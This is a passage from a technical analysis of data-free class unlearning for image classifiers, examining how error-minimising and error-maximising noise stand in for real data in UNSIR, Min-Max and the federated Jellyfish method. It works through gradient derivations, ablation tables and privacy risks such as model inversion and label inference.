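| Relabel as "dog" | 10 | −0.90 | +0.94 | −0.04 | 0.656 |
| Gradient ascent on "cat" | 0.5 | −0.005 | +0.003 | +0.002 | 0.899 |
| Relabel as "dog" | 0.5 | −0.045 | +0.047 | −0.002 | 0.893 |

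With an overlap of 0.5 instead of 10, every change is twenty times smaller, and neither update has much effect on the photograph.

Gradient ascent also starts slowly on noise that the classifier already classifies with confidence. If the "cat" probability on the noise were 0.999, the first ascent step would lower the photograph's "cat" score by only 0.001, while relabelling would lower it by almost 1. Ascent speeds up as the classifier becomes less confident, so the slow start only delays it. The overlap still limits how much each later step lowers the photograph's score.

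The formula also implies that, through the last layer, error-maximising noise meant to erase cats can raise a photograph's "cat" score but never lower it. Many image classifiers use ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero, so their features are never negative and neither is the overlap. UNSIR and Min-Max train on this noise under the label "cat", where $p_{\text{cat}}(\tilde{x})$ is close to zero and the correct value is 1. The photograph's "cat" score therefore changes by $+\eta(1 - p_{\text{cat}}(\tilde{x}))$ times the overlap, which cannot be negative, and the scores for all the other classes fall or stay the same.

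Any forgetting caused by this noise must therefore come from the earlier layers, where the update changes the features. Other inputs in the same batch can still lower the "cat" score through the last layer, but only in proportion to the "cat" probability the classifier gives them. In UNSIR, those inputs are real photographs. Once the noise has raised their "cat" scores, training on them lowers those scores again, and lowers them for cat photographs too, which would explain why the model forgets so much during the repair step.

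LeNet on SVHN behaved as the last-layer formula predicts. Its accuracy rose by eight points on the digit it was meant to forget and fell by four on the others, as it would if the model were classifying more images of every kind as that digit. Tarun and colleagues report a result that supports the same explanation. They ran UNSIR with only 50 photographs from each retained class, so that the noise dominated the impair step. Afterwards ResNet-18 scored 13.95 per cent on the retained classes and 43.43 per cent on the class it was meant to forget.

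Neither result proves the explanation. Chundawat and colleagues do not report which classes LeNet confused, and three short training steps may have changed the accuracy for an unrelated reason. On CIFAR-10 the same network's forget accuracy fell by 41 points, but the learning rate was ten times higher and may have changed the earlier layers more. Updating only the last layer, and then only the earlier layers, would show whether the explanation is right.

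### Error-minimising noise in two opposite roles

Error-minimising and error-maximising noise can both make photographs unlearnable, and Zhang and colleagues judge that error-minimising noise often protects better when all the images in a class share one pattern. In unlearning, the same kind of noise can serve different purposes.

| Method | Stand-in for the forgotten class | Stand-in for the retained classes | Effect of the update on the forgotten class's stand-in |
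|---|---|---|---|
| UNSIR | Error-maximising noise | Real photographs | Lowers the loss |
| Min-Max | Error-maximising noise | Error-minimising noise | Lowers the loss |
| Jellyfish | Error-minimising noise | Error-minimising noise, in an optional repair step | Raises the loss |

Min-Max therefore tries to hold down the loss on error-minimising noise, while Jellyfish mainly drives it up.

A near-zero loss makes the first step of gradient ascent weak when the noise stands in for the forgotten class. It is also a drawback when the noise stands in for the retained classes, because the gap between prediction and label is already close to zero and the noise has almost no effect on the weights at the start. The error-maximising noise in the same batch has a gap of nearly 1, so the first Min-Max update is almost entirely damage. The retained noise begins to pull the weights back only after its own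 loss has risen, and it restores the classifier's response to noise, which helps with dog photographs only as far as they overlap with that noise.

An experiment on copying networks shows how little a network can learn from this kind of noise. In *Dreaming to Distill*, Yin, Molchanov and colleagues (2019) optimised random pixels to minimise the classification loss of a network trained on CIFAR-10, then used the results to teach a new network to imitate it. The new network reached at most 13.6 per cent accuracy on real photographs, where guessing gives 10. A penalty that favoured smoother images raised this to between 30 and 40 per cent. When they also made the images match the average feature values that the trained network had stored from its original data, accuracy rose to between 84 and 91 per cent. Training a network from scratch is harder than preserving what a trained classifier has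 already learned, so the 13.6 per cent figure doesn't apply directly to unlearning, but it makes the failure of Min-Max's repair step unsurprising.

Standing in for the retained classes is also harder than standing in for the forgotten one. To preserve nine classes, the stand-ins must preserve everything the classifier uses to tell them apart, while forgetting one class might only require lowering one score. *Representation Unlearning* (2026) has evidence of this asymmetry from a method that uses no noise images. Its zero-shot version substitutes each class's last-layer weight vector for the features of that class. When the experimenters corrupted those vectors with random noise, retained accuracy fell while accuracy on the forgotten classes stayed near zero. The poor results of error-minimising noise in Min-Max are therefore weak evidence against using it as Jellyfish does.

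### How large is the overlap likely to be?

A classifier can be almost certain about an input in which people can't recognise anything. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, evolved patterns of static that LeNet classified as particular digits with 99.99 per cent confidence. They did the same to AlexNet, a larger network trained on ImageNet, using gradient ascent on the pixels, which is essentially how error-minimising noise is made. Their explanation is that a classifier only has to draw boundaries between classes. The region it assigns to "lion" can be far larger than the part that real lions occupy, and an optimiser can stop anywhere in that region.

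Nguyen and colleagues then tried to correct the fault by retraining the networks with a separate class for the fooling images. Even after 15 rounds, with such images making up a quarter of the training set, new ones still fooled LeNet with 99.99 per cent confidence. The retrained networks made about as many errors on real images as before, so a network can learn to reject thousands of false threes and still recognise real ones. But real threes stayed in the training data throughout and would have corrected any damage, whereas in unlearning there are no real examples of the forgotten class to do this.

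The fooling images were related to the classes the network assigned them. Of the patterned images evolved to fool one ImageNet network, about two thirds received the same label from a second network that differed only in its random starting weights. Many contained something typical of the class, such as red stitching on white for a baseball. An optimiser only has to produce the features that distinguish a class, and it leaves out the rest of what photographs of that class have in common.

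Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) made a more direct measurement in *Don't trust your eyes*. They compared how each layer of Inception-V1, another ImageNet network, responded to real photographs and to images optimised to activate one class in its last layer. On their similarity scale, photographs of the same class score 1 and photographs of different classes score 0. Through the first two thirds of the network, the optimised images scored about 0, so a "cat" image was no closer to real cats than a photograph of a pizza would be. The similarity rose only in the last third.

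This suggests that the noise overlaps usefully with photographs of its class in the late layers, but the overlap is poorly targeted in earlier ones. In every earlier layer, as in the last, the effect of a weight change on a photograph depends on how far the photograph and the noise activate the same inputs to that layer. If noise for "cat" resembles cats in the earlier layers no more than it resembles pizzas, changing those layers should disturb all classes to a similar degree. That is roughly what happened in Min-Max, whose error-maximising noise can cause forgetting only through the earlier layers. The measurements are not conclusive, because Geirhos and colleagues ranked activations instead of taking dot products, and optimised images often produce unusually large activations, which would increase the overlap.

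A more hopeful argument applies to the last layer. Networks trained for a long time often show neural collapse, in which the features of each class gather around a single point and the weight vector for the class lines up with the direction from the average of all classes to that point. Where this occurs, noise with a high "cat" score must overlap more with the average cat than with the average training image, because the score measures that difference. A last-layer update on the noise would then affect cats more than other images. *Representation Unlearning* depends on the same property, and its zero-shot analysis shows that any mismatch between the weights and the real features limits how much retained accuracy can survive.

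High overlap is also possible without any visible resemblance. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, started from white noise and changed it until its activations in a chosen layer matched those of a real image. The correlations were close to 1, and every later layer also matched. For late layers, the results often still looked like noise, and people asked to name the object did little better than chance. But the optimiser's target was the real image's activations, which are hundreds or thousands of numbers, whereas error-minimising noise is made from only a class label. A strictly zero-shot method has no photographs to take such a target from. A Jellyfish client may still have them, but if it sent the server noise built to reproduce their features, it would reveal information about the pictures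 it wanted to keep private.

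## How does unlearning on error-minimising noise work, step by step?

In Jellyfish, a client makes error-minimising noise for the class it wants removed and sends it to the server. The server weakens part of the network's response to the noise, then trains the model to stop assigning the noise to that class while keeping the weights close to their original values. If the model gets worse at the other classes, an optional last stage uses more noise to try to restore its performance on them.

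### Making the noise

To remove "cat", the client draws random values from a standard normal distribution in the shape of a batch of images. It keeps the model's weights fixed and changes the pixels to minimise

$$\mathcal{L}_{N_f} = \frac{1}{n_B}\sum_{j=1}^{n_B} -y_f(j)\,\log M(N_f(j))$$

Here $N_f(j)$ is the $j$-th of $n_B$ batches of noise, $y_f(j)$ is the label "cat", and $M(N_f(j))$ is the model's predicted probabilities for the noise. This is the ordinary cross-entropy loss. The client runs a fixed number of epochs, which Wang and colleagues do not report, without checking how low the loss is. As with the error-minimising noise in Min-Max, there is no limit or penalty on pixel values.

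The paper's pseudocode differs from this description, which could matter. It draws fresh noise at the start of every epoch, then updates it once for each batch of the client's real pictures. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training pictures per class, or 40 batches of up to 128. A client with a tenth of them would have four batches, so its noise would get only four updates per epoch. Whether that is enough for the model to confidently classify the noise as "cat" depends on the step size.

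When several clients ask for deletions, the server pools their noise into one set. Wang and colleagues write the pooled objective as the average of the clients' losses:

$$\bar{\mathcal{L}} = \frac{1}{n_f}\sum_{i=1}^{n_f} \mathcal{L}_i$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_i$ is the loss above, computed on client $i$'s noise. Each of the $n_f$ clients counts equally, however many batches it sends. The paper argues that averaging evens out differences in noise quality, but averaging the losses does not improve any individual input, and badly optimised noise stays in the set.

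### Quietening the weak channels

Unlearning the class "cat" can make a model worse at recognising "dog" because the two classes share features. Wang and colleagues first try to reduce this sharing, in a stage they call knowledge disentanglement. It acts on the last convolutional layer, whose output has $C$ channels. Each channel is a grid of numbers showing how strongly one learned pattern appears at each position in the image.

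The server runs the noise through the model and measures each channel's activity by its L1 norm $\|F_i\|_1$, the sum of the absolute values in the grid. It sets a threshold $Thr$ that leaves the most active fraction $\alpha$ of the channels above it, and then trains the weights to minimise the activity of the rest:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{disentangle}} = \frac{1}{(1-\alpha)C}\sum_{i:\,\|F_i\|_1 < Thr} \|F_i\|_1$$

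The experiments use $\alpha = 0.9$, so the loss acts on only the weakest tenth of the channels. For CIFAR-10, the network is ResNet32. The last convolutional layer of a standard ResNet32 has 64 channels, so the loss acts on about six of them.

The last-layer formula for the overlap shows how this could help. If a channel does not activate on the noise, the later unlearning steps don't change the last-layer weights attached to it, so any contribution those weights make to predicting "dog" is preserved.

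However, nothing in this stage protects the other classes. The same weights produce a channel's response to the noise and to images of dogs, so weakening its response to the noise may also weaken its response to dogs. The loss also measures activity only on the noise, so a channel that responds weakly to the noise may still respond strongly to real images of cats.

### Three losses for forgetting

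The server next trains the model on the noise with a loss in three parts:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{unlearn}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{hard}} + \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\mathcal{L}_{\text{confusion}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{distillation}}\big)$$

Wang and colleagues chose the weight of one half for the last two losses after a grid search on CIFAR-10, using validation data taken from the training set. A model owner without data could not repeat that search and would have to reuse the same weights.

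The hard loss penalises the right answer:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{hard}} = \sum_{(x_f, y_f)} y_f \log M(x_f)$$

The inputs $x_f$ are the noise. This is cross-entropy without its minus sign, so minimising it is gradient ascent on the label "cat".

The confusion loss supplies a new answer. For each noise input, the server finds the most likely class other than "cat" and trains the model towards it:

$$y_{\text{fake}} = \arg\max_{i \neq y_f} P_{x_f}^M(i), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{confusion}} = -\sum_{x_f} y_{\text{fake}} \log M(x_f)$$

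$P_{x_f}^M(i)$ is the probability the model gives to class $i$. After unlearning, the model is meant to put a forgotten picture into the most similar remaining class rather than guess at random. The second most likely class for a real cat photograph might well be "dog", but a similar class is less certain to come second for noise. The optimiser has pushed the probability of every class except "cat" close to zero, and the order of those classes may depend on the random starting pixels.

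The distillation loss trains the model to imitate an "incompetent teacher", a network that has not learned the forgotten class. Wang and colleagues add it for cases in which several wrong classes are about equally likely, so that the confusion loss has no clear target. With $N_T$ teachers, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{distillation}} = \frac{1}{N_T}\sum_{i=1}^{N_T} D_{KL}\big(P^{T_i}_{x_f}\,\|\,P^{M}_{x_f}\big)$$

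$D_{KL}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the teacher's and is zero when they match. Both sets of probabilities come from a softmax applied to scores that have been divided by a number called the temperature. Higher temperatures make the probabilities more even.

The pseudocode uses the global model's initial weights, from before any training, as the teacher. An untrained network is a common choice. *RULER* (2026) describes a version that trains a copy of the original model for ten epochs to match a frozen, randomly initialised teacher on the forget set, while training on true labels preserves performance on the retain set. *Class-wise Federated Unlearning* (2023) labels the forgotten data with the average predictions of several untrained networks. It argues that a model learns these labels more easily than arbitrary ones, although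 untrained networks can still be biased on particular inputs. Both methods give the teacher real data, whereas Jellyfish gives it only noise.

### How the three losses add up

A short calculation, which is not in the *Jellyfish* paper, shows what the three losses do together. Assume that all three are averages over the batch and that the temperature is 1. Write $p$ for the model's probabilities on one noise input, $t$ for the teacher's, $y$ for the vector with 1 at "cat" and 0 elsewhere, and $f$ for the same kind of vector with its 1 at the runner-up. The gradients with respect to the scores are $y - p$ for the hard loss, $\tfrac12(p - f)$ for the weighted confusion loss and $\tfrac12(p - t)$ for the weighted distillation loss. The terms in $p$ cancel:

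$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\text{unlearn}}}{\partial z} = y - \tfrac{1}{2} f - \tfrac{1}{2} t$$

So the total push does not depend on what the model currently predicts. The table uses the invented classifier from earlier, whose predicted probabilities for the noise are 0.90 for cat, 0.06 for dog and 0.04 for truck, and a teacher that gives each class a probability of one third. The later columns assume the model's probabilities have changed to 0, 0.80 and 0.20. A minus sign means the loss pushes the score down.

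| Loss, with its weight | Cat, at first | Dog, at first | Truck, at first | Cat, later | Dog, later | Truck, later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | −0.10 | +0.06 | +0.04 | −1.00 | +0.80 | +0.20 |
| Confusion | −0.45 | +0.47 | −0.02 | 0 | +0.10 | −0.10 |
| Distillation | −0.28 | +0.14 | +0.15 | +0.17 | −0.23 | +0.07 |
| Total | −0.83 | +0.67 | +0.17 | −0.83 | +0.67 | +0.17 |

Combining the confusion and distillation losses with the hard loss avoids the slow start that gradient ascent has on noise the model classifies confidently. The confusion and distillation losses cause most of the change in the model at first, and the hard loss causes most of it once the model has become less confident. The effect on a real photograph still depends on how much the photograph overlaps with the noise.

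But the push also never fades, because the loss keeps falling for as long as the "cat" score falls, so it has no minimum at which training would settle. At other temperatures the terms do not cancel exactly, but there is still no minimum. Nor is there one if the server follows the printed formulas literally, which sum the first two losses over the batch and average the third, making distillation much weaker. Either the number of epochs or the terms that limit movement of the weights must therefore stop the model from drifting away.

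### Holding the weights in place

An unlearning method with access to the retain set would add a loss on real photographs of the other classes. In its unlearning stage Jellyfish has no substitute for those photographs, noise or otherwise. It uses the weights themselves:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{drift}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\|\omega^{un} - \omega^t\|_2^2$$

Here $\omega^t$ are the weights before unlearning and $\omega^{un}$ are the current weights. The gradient of this loss is $\omega^{un} - \omega^t$, the displacement so far. Wang and colleagues list a learning rate of 0.01 for their experiments. At that rate, one plain gradient step on this loss undoes 1 per cent of the displacement.

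The drift loss needs no data, but it treats a weight that matters a lot for dogs the same as one that hardly matters for anything. In the pseudocode, the server also saves the reference weights before the disentangling stage, so at the start of unlearning the drift loss pulls the model back towards its more entangled state.

The server now has two gradients, $g_f$ from the unlearning loss and $g_r$ from the drift loss. If the angle between them is more than 90 degrees, it removes the part of $g_f$ that opposes $g_r$:

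$$g_f' = g_f - \frac{g_r \cdot g_f}{\|g_r\|^2}\,g_r \quad \text{if } g_r \cdot g_f < 0$$

Otherwise $g_f$ stays as it is. The server then adds the two and takes a step against $G = g_f' + g_r$.

The projection comes from work on training one network on several tasks. *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning* (2020) removes the part of each task's gradient that conflicts with another's. *Learning to Unlearn for Robust Machine Unlearning* (Huang, Foo and Liu, 2024) changes only the forgetting gradient, and Jellyfish adopts its formula. However, Huang, Foo and Liu computed $g_r$ from real retained data, up to 30 per cent of the retain set, so it reflects which changes would hurt the retained classes. Jellyfish uses the drift gradient instead, which depends only on how far the weights have moved from their old values. Its projection therefore helps keep the weights near those values, which protects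 accuracy on dogs only indirectly.

It also creates a problem. Most of the displacement comes from earlier forgetting steps, so the next forgetting gradient will usually conflict with it. The projection then removes exactly the part that would take the model further in the direction it has already gone. Writing $d$ for the displacement and $\mu$ for the learning rate, one plain gradient step after a projection gives

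$$\|d_{\text{new}}\|^2 = (1-\mu)^2\,\|d\|^2 + \mu^2\,\|g_f'\|^2$$

If $\mu$ were 0.01 and the projected gradient kept a constant length, the displacement would settle at about 7 per cent of that length. A steady forgetting gradient could move the weights by its full length if the server added the two gradients instead. Together, the drift loss and projection could therefore prevent much of the forgetting.

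### The mask on the drift term

The last component exempts some weights from the drift loss. The server computes the ordinary cross-entropy loss $l$ of the noise in the original model, takes its gradient, and compares the size of each entry with a threshold $\pi$:

$$m_s = \mathbf{1}\big(|\nabla_\omega\, l(x_f, y_f; \omega^t)| < \pi\big), \qquad g_r' = g_r \odot m_s$$

The mask $m_s$ is 1 where the gradient is small and 0 where it is large, and $\odot$ multiplies the two vectors entry by entry. Wang and colleagues consider the weights with large gradients most closely tied to the forgotten class. The mask stops the drift loss from pulling these weights back, which would restore what the model is supposed to forget.

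The order of masking and projection matters a great deal. The text describes the projection first, while the pseudocode applies the mask first. For example, suppose a model has two weights, A and B, and only A is tied to "cat". Forgetting has lowered A by 0.3 and B by 0.1, so $g_r = (-0.3, -0.1)$, and the next forgetting gradient is $g_f = (3, 1)$. The table shows the combined gradient $G$, where a positive value means the next step moves the weight further from its original value and a negative value means it moves the weight back.

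| Treatment of the two gradients | Weight A (tied to "cat") | Weight B |
|---|---|---|
| Simple addition | +2.7 | +0.9 |
| Projection without a mask | −0.3 | −0.1 |
| Projection, then mask | 0 | −0.1 |
| Mask, then projection | +3.0 | −0.1 |

Only the pseudocode's order achieves the design's aim of changing the weights tied to "cat" while leaving the others near their old values. The example is extreme because $g_f$ points exactly against the displacement, but it would help explain why the model kept most of its accuracy on the forgotten class when Wang and colleagues removed the mask.

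The threshold is hard to choose with this kind of noise because the gradient shrinks with the gap between prediction and label, which the client has made as small as it could. At a "cat" probability of 0.999, the gap on the "cat" score is a hundredth of what it is at 0.9. A fixed threshold that masks a sensible number of weights for one batch could mask none for a batch whose predictions are closer to the labels, and the projection would then block the forgetting. A threshold that always masked the same share of the weights would avoid this. Wang and colleagues give no value for $\pi$ and do not explain how they chose it. Their pseudocode passes the forgetting gradient $g_f$ to the masking step instead of the cross-entropy gradient, and $g_f$ does not shrink in the same way.

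### The optional repair

The server sends the new model to all clients, and each one measures how far accuracy has fallen on its own remaining data, as a percentage of the accuracy before unlearning. A fall from 90 to 81 per cent, for example, counts as a 10 per cent drop. If the drop exceeds a threshold $\delta$, the client may ask for a repair. The client makes error-minimising noise for the classes it still holds, using the same loss as before with the retained labels, and the server trains the global model on this noise. As in Min-Max, the noise stands in for the classes to keep. The server repairs the model only once per unlearning request, so clients don't set off repeated rounds.

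The result should depend heavily on which model the client uses to make the noise. If the client uses the damaged model it has just received, that model already confidently classifies the noise as "dog", so training on the noise can teach it very little. Noise made with the original model could transfer some of what that model had learned. The pseudocode makes both sets of noise before any unlearning, and so from the original model, which is more promising. In the written description, clients make the repair noise only after they notice a drop, and it is unclear which model they use.

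It is also unclear which loss is used for training. The pseudocode uses the mean squared error between the model's output and the label, but the text refers to the cross-entropy loss that clients use to make the noise. A second uncertainty is how the server combines repair noise from several clients. The text describes an average weighted by the size of each client's remaining dataset. Averaging works for the weights of models trained from a common starting point, but if the server averaged the pixels of separately optimised noise images, the patterns could partly cancel, and the model might not recognise the result as a dog. Pooling the images, as in the unlearning stage, would avoid that risk.

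### What the noise contains

The loss that produces the noise involves the model, the label and the noise. The pseudocode loads the client's pictures but uses only their dimensions, their labels and the number of batches. The noise therefore adds no information about the content of the pictures for anyone who already has the model. The client could delete the pictures before making the noise, which fits the stated aim of letting people delete their data immediately. The number of batches reveals roughly how many pictures there were, because the client makes one batch of noise for each batch of data.

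Wang and colleagues go further and describe the noise as free of recognisable features from the private dataset. The procedure does not guarantee this, because the model itself has learned from that dataset. Searching for an input that a model assigns to a chosen class is also a known privacy attack, called model inversion. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Model Inversion Attacks*, write the attack as

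$$\hat{x}^* = \arg\min_{\hat{x}}\; \mathcal{L}(f_\theta(\hat{x}), y) + \lambda R(\hat{x})$$

The first term is the loss a Jellyfish client minimises. The second, $R$, favours inputs that look like natural images, and Jellyfish omits it.

The attack can work without that second term. Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart (2015), in *Model Inversion Attacks that Exploit Confidence Information and Basic Countermeasures*, trained small face-recognition models on seven photographs of each of 40 people. Starting from a blank image, they used gradient descent to raise the model's confidence in one person's name. They then asked online workers to match the result to one of five faces or say that the person was not among them. The attack on the simplest model, which had no hidden layers, used no image prior and took 1.4 seconds on average. Workers were right 75 per cent of the time overall on its images,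 and identified the person in up to 87 per cent of the cases where the face was present. Images from the two models with hidden layers were fainter or blurrier, and workers did worse on them, though still at least twice as well as by guessing.

Deeper networks usually reveal less about their training data. According to Zhou and colleagues, searching the pixels of a deep model tends to produce inputs that score highly but have no visible meaning. Nguyen and colleagues found that penalising large pixel values made their gradient-ascent images more recognisable, so the lack of any penalty in Jellyfish probably helps privacy. Still, *Reconstructing Training Data From Real World Models Trained with Transfer Learning* (2024) describes some images from this kind of search as "somewhat semantically related" to the training classes. The risk is highest when all the pictures with a label look alike,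 and *Investigating Privacy Attacks in the Gray-Box Setting to Enhance Collaborative Learning Schemes* (2024) gives one person's face as the example. A class unlearning request is also most likely to concern personal data in that case.

The noise gives no extra information to a server that holds the model, since the server could run the same search itself. Someone who intercepted the noise but did not have the model might learn something from it.

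### What sending the noise protects

If the server can run the search itself, the client could send just the word "cat" and let the server make the noise, with the same protection for the client's pictures. The *Jellyfish* paper is inconsistent about who makes the noise. In its overview, the server generates the proxy data, but in the detailed method, clients train the noise and send it to the server. According to the description of the experiments, the server "cannot access any form of raw or proxy data". This contradicts the method as described, because the server runs the disentangling and unlearning stages on the noise.

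Other systems generate their inputs on the server. In *FedCARE* (2026), the server trains a generator from the global model without any client data, and can reuse the generator for later requests. The generator's outputs stand in for retained data, but the same arrangement would work just as well for Jellyfish's noise, and phones and other small devices would not have to optimise the noise themselves.

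During unlearning, a Jellyfish client sends neither its pictures nor an update computed from them, which avoids two privacy risks. In *Forgetting to Witness* (2026), which also uses an incompetent teacher, the server collects the users' actual deletion data. In the set-up that *DRAUN* (2025) describes as standard, clients keep their pictures, run the unlearning steps locally and send back the updated model, but a curious server can try to reconstruct the pictures from the update. A Jellyfish client still cannot take back the updates it sent during the original training, which a server may have kept.

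The request still reveals the class. The server needs the label to compute the hard loss, and even if the message left it out, the server could find it by running the noise through the model. In *Label Inference Attacks against Federated Unlearning*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2025) showed that a server can also infer the forgotten label by comparing the models from before and after unlearning. When the clients' data had similar distributions, their attack succeeded every time for whole classes. It also succeeded in 62.3 to 93 per cent of cases when a client removed only 1 per cent of its data. Their example is a patient who asks for medical records to be removed from a shared diagnostic model. The label there is the diagnosis, which may be more sensitive than anything visible in the pictures.

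The noise also contains nothing that identifies the client who sent it. The server cannot tell whether noise for "cat" came from a client with a thousand cat pictures or a client with none. Nor can it use the noise to remove the influence of only that client's pictures, so a successful update removes the class for every client. Wang and colleagues discuss defences against malicious clients, but those defences inspect the model updates that clients send during training, and would not detect a false request to delete a class that other clients still need.

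## Does unlearning on noise match unlearning on the real data?

Unlearning on noise nearly matched unlearning on the real data in the one comparison that Wang and colleagues report with full figures. They used Jellyfish to remove one class from a CIFAR-10 classifier, once with error-minimising noise in place of the forget set and once with the real photographs. Both versions reduced test accuracy on the forgotten class to zero. Accuracy on the other nine classes was 87.85 per cent with noise and 88.56 per cent with photographs, a difference of about 64 images in 9,000.

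They also measured the L2 distance to the retrained model, which is smaller when the two models' predictions are more alike. It was 0.128 with noise and 0.106 with photographs, so Jellyfish does not reproduce retraining even with the real data. The retrained model scored 91.70 per cent on the nine classes, 3.1 points above the photograph version and 3.9 above the noise version. On either measure, less than a fifth of the noise version's shortfall comes from using noise, and the rest comes from the unlearning procedure.

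Even the 0.71-point gap may not be due to the noise. In their main results, Wang and colleagues report 87.23 per cent for Jellyfish on what appears to be the same task, 0.62 points below the figure in the direct comparison. The two Jellyfish results therefore differ by almost as much as the results for noise and photographs.

The comparison tests only the noise that replaces the forgotten class, since neither version uses real or synthetic retained data in the unlearning stage. Wang and colleagues also tuned their loss weights on this task, so other tasks are a harder test. They made the same comparison on MNIST and CIFAR-100, and their chart shows similar accuracies for noise and real images there too. The gap was largest when they removed 20 classes from CIFAR-100. They call that gap acceptable but don't say how large a gap would be unacceptable.

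### Zero accuracy is easy to reach

Noise and photographs may both reach zero because the target is undemanding. The last layer of most networks adds a constant $b_k$ to each class score, which the earlier calculation of overlap left out:

$$z_k = w_k \cdot h(x) + b_k$$

A gradient step changes the constant $b_k$ by an amount that does not depend on the features $h(x)$. When training lowers the "cat" score on noise, it also lowers the "cat" constant, which lowers the "cat" score of every photograph, even those that have no overlap with the noise.

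Suppose a cat photograph scores 9 for "cat" and 5 for "dog", and a dog photograph scores 3 for "cat" and 8 for "dog". Lowering the constant added to the "cat" score by 5 changes the first photograph's label to "dog" and doesn't change the second's. If the constant is low enough, the classifier never outputs "cat" but still recognises everything else, even though the features it uses to recognise cats are intact.

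We can't tell from Wang and colleagues' results how much of the forgetting happens this way. They compare optimised noise only with real photographs, so they don't test whether the optimisation achieves anything. A simple control would be to run the same procedure on random pixels labelled "cat", without optimising them first. If accuracy on the class still fell to zero with little damage to the other classes, the error-minimising step would be unnecessary.

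### Which parts of Jellyfish do the forgetting?

Wang and colleagues also ran an ablation study, removing one component of Jellyfish at a time. The task was again to forget one class from CIFAR-10. The original model scored 90.13 per cent on the retained classes and 94.60 per cent on the class to be forgotten.

| Version | Retained accuracy (%) | Forget accuracy (%) | L2 distance to the retrained model |
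|---|---|---|---|
| Complete, with noise | 87.85 | 0 | 0.128 |
| Complete, with real photographs | 88.56 | 0 | 0.106 |
| No disentangling stage | 84.02 | 0 | 0.283 |
| No projection of the forgetting gradient | 75.20 | 0 | 0.599 |
| No gradient mask | 90.21 | 81.10 | 0.944 |
| No hard loss | 97.87 | 32.60 | 0.938 |
| No confusion loss | 85.60 | 0 | 0.221 |
| No distillation loss | 87.13 | 0 | 0.177 |
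| No drift loss | 84.02 | 0 | 0.296 |

Removing any one component changed the L2 distance more than replacing the noise with photographs did. This suggests that the procedure around the noise matters more than whether the inputs are real.

Without the gradient mask, the model barely changed and still recognised 81.10 per cent of the class it was meant to forget. Wang and colleagues conclude that the mask is crucial to forgetting, but the version without the drift loss suggests a narrower role. Without that loss, the forgetting gradient has nothing to conflict with, so neither the projection nor the mask has any effect. Yet that version forgot the class completely. The mask seems to be necessary only because the drift loss and the projection otherwise block the forgetting, as in the earlier example with two weights. Together the three components add 3.8 points of retained accuracy.

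The version without the projection keeps the drift loss and the mask, but its retained accuracy is almost nine points lower than when all three are missing. This is harder to explain, because pulling weights back towards a good model should not do that much harm. The results may vary a lot from run to run.

The hard loss matters for a different reason. In the earlier calculation, the three forgetting losses together pushed down the "cat" score with a force that never faded. Without the hard loss, the gradient with respect to the scores becomes

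$$p - \tfrac{1}{2}f - \tfrac{1}{2}t$$

This is zero when the model's probabilities $p$ are halfway between the runner-up vector $f$ and the teacher's probabilities $t$. With ten classes and a teacher that gives each a probability of 0.1, training would settle with the model giving the noise a probability of 0.05 for "cat" and 0.55 for the runner-up. The model would then no longer classify the noise as "cat", but in Wang and colleagues' test it still correctly classified 32.60 per cent of the real images in the forgotten class.

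The shortcut experiments gave reason to fear this outcome. The hard loss would prevent it by continuing to change the model after it has stopped recognising the noise, until it no longer gives real photographs the label either. But Wang and colleagues did not run this version with real photographs, and unlearning on those might also have left some recognition. The drift loss may also have stopped the forgetting early.

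Something is also wrong with that row of the table. Its retained accuracy of 97.87 per cent is almost eight points above the original model's and six above the retrained model's. Removing one loss from an unlearning method cannot plausibly improve a classifier that much. The figure would be normal for training images, on which the complete Jellyfish method scored 98.49 per cent, so Wang and colleagues may have mixed results from two datasets. If so, the 32.60 per cent figure is doubtful too.

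A separate experiment supports the disentangling stage. Wang and colleagues removed each CIFAR-10 class in turn and compared accuracy on the other classes with and without the stage. Accuracy was generally higher and varied less with it. The stage suppresses a tenth of one layer's channels, which seems a small change for an effect of nearly four points in the ablation.

### Comparison with methods that use real data

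For their main results, Wang and colleagues trained LeNet-5 on MNIST, ResNet32 on CIFAR-10 and ResNet56 on CIFAR-100. They removed either one class or a fifth of the classes and compared Jellyfish with nine baselines. These included retraining, gradient ascent on the forget set, training on the forget set with random labels, fine-tuning on the retain set at a high learning rate, and imitating an incompetent teacher.

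The remaining four baselines are published methods. SCRUB also trains the model against a teacher, NegGrad+ combines gradient ascent with a loss on retained data, and CONFUSE combines a confusion loss with changes to the weights most closely tied to the forgotten data. QuickDrop runs gradient ascent on a small synthetic dataset distilled from the real one, then fine-tunes on a few original images. Most of the baselines ran on the server with direct access to data that Jellyfish does not use.

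Each cell below gives test accuracy on the retained classes, then on the forgotten ones, in per cent.

| Data and classes removed | Original | Retrained | Gradient ascent | SCRUB | CONFUSE | Jellyfish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 1 | 98.90 / 99.59 | 99.04 / 0 | 93.11 / 0 | 96.76 / 0 | 95.08 / 1.73 | 97.85 / 0 |
| MNIST, 2 | 99.06 / 99.38 | 97.53 / 0 | 92.79 / 0.16 | 91.28 / 0.03 | 89.34 / 4.11 | 90.84 / 0 |
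| CIFAR-10, 1 | 90.13 / 94.60 | 91.70 / 0 | 85.73 / 0.60 | 88.50 / 1.10 | 85.71 / 9.00 | 87.23 / 0 |
| CIFAR-10, 2 | 90.13 / 93.55 | 90.10 / 0 | 82.06 / 0.25 | 85.99 / 0.85 | 86.85 / 0.65 | 87.39 / 0.15 |
| CIFAR-100, 1 | 64.43 / 84.00 | 80.71 / 0 | 63.70 / 1.00 | 64.36 / 0.96 | 78.24 / 1.00 | 78.45 / 1.00 |
| CIFAR-100, 20 | 64.43 / 63.60 | 78.13 / 0 | 47.35 / 0 | 50.46 / 2.11 | 58.75 / 2.90 | 58.79 / 1.25 |

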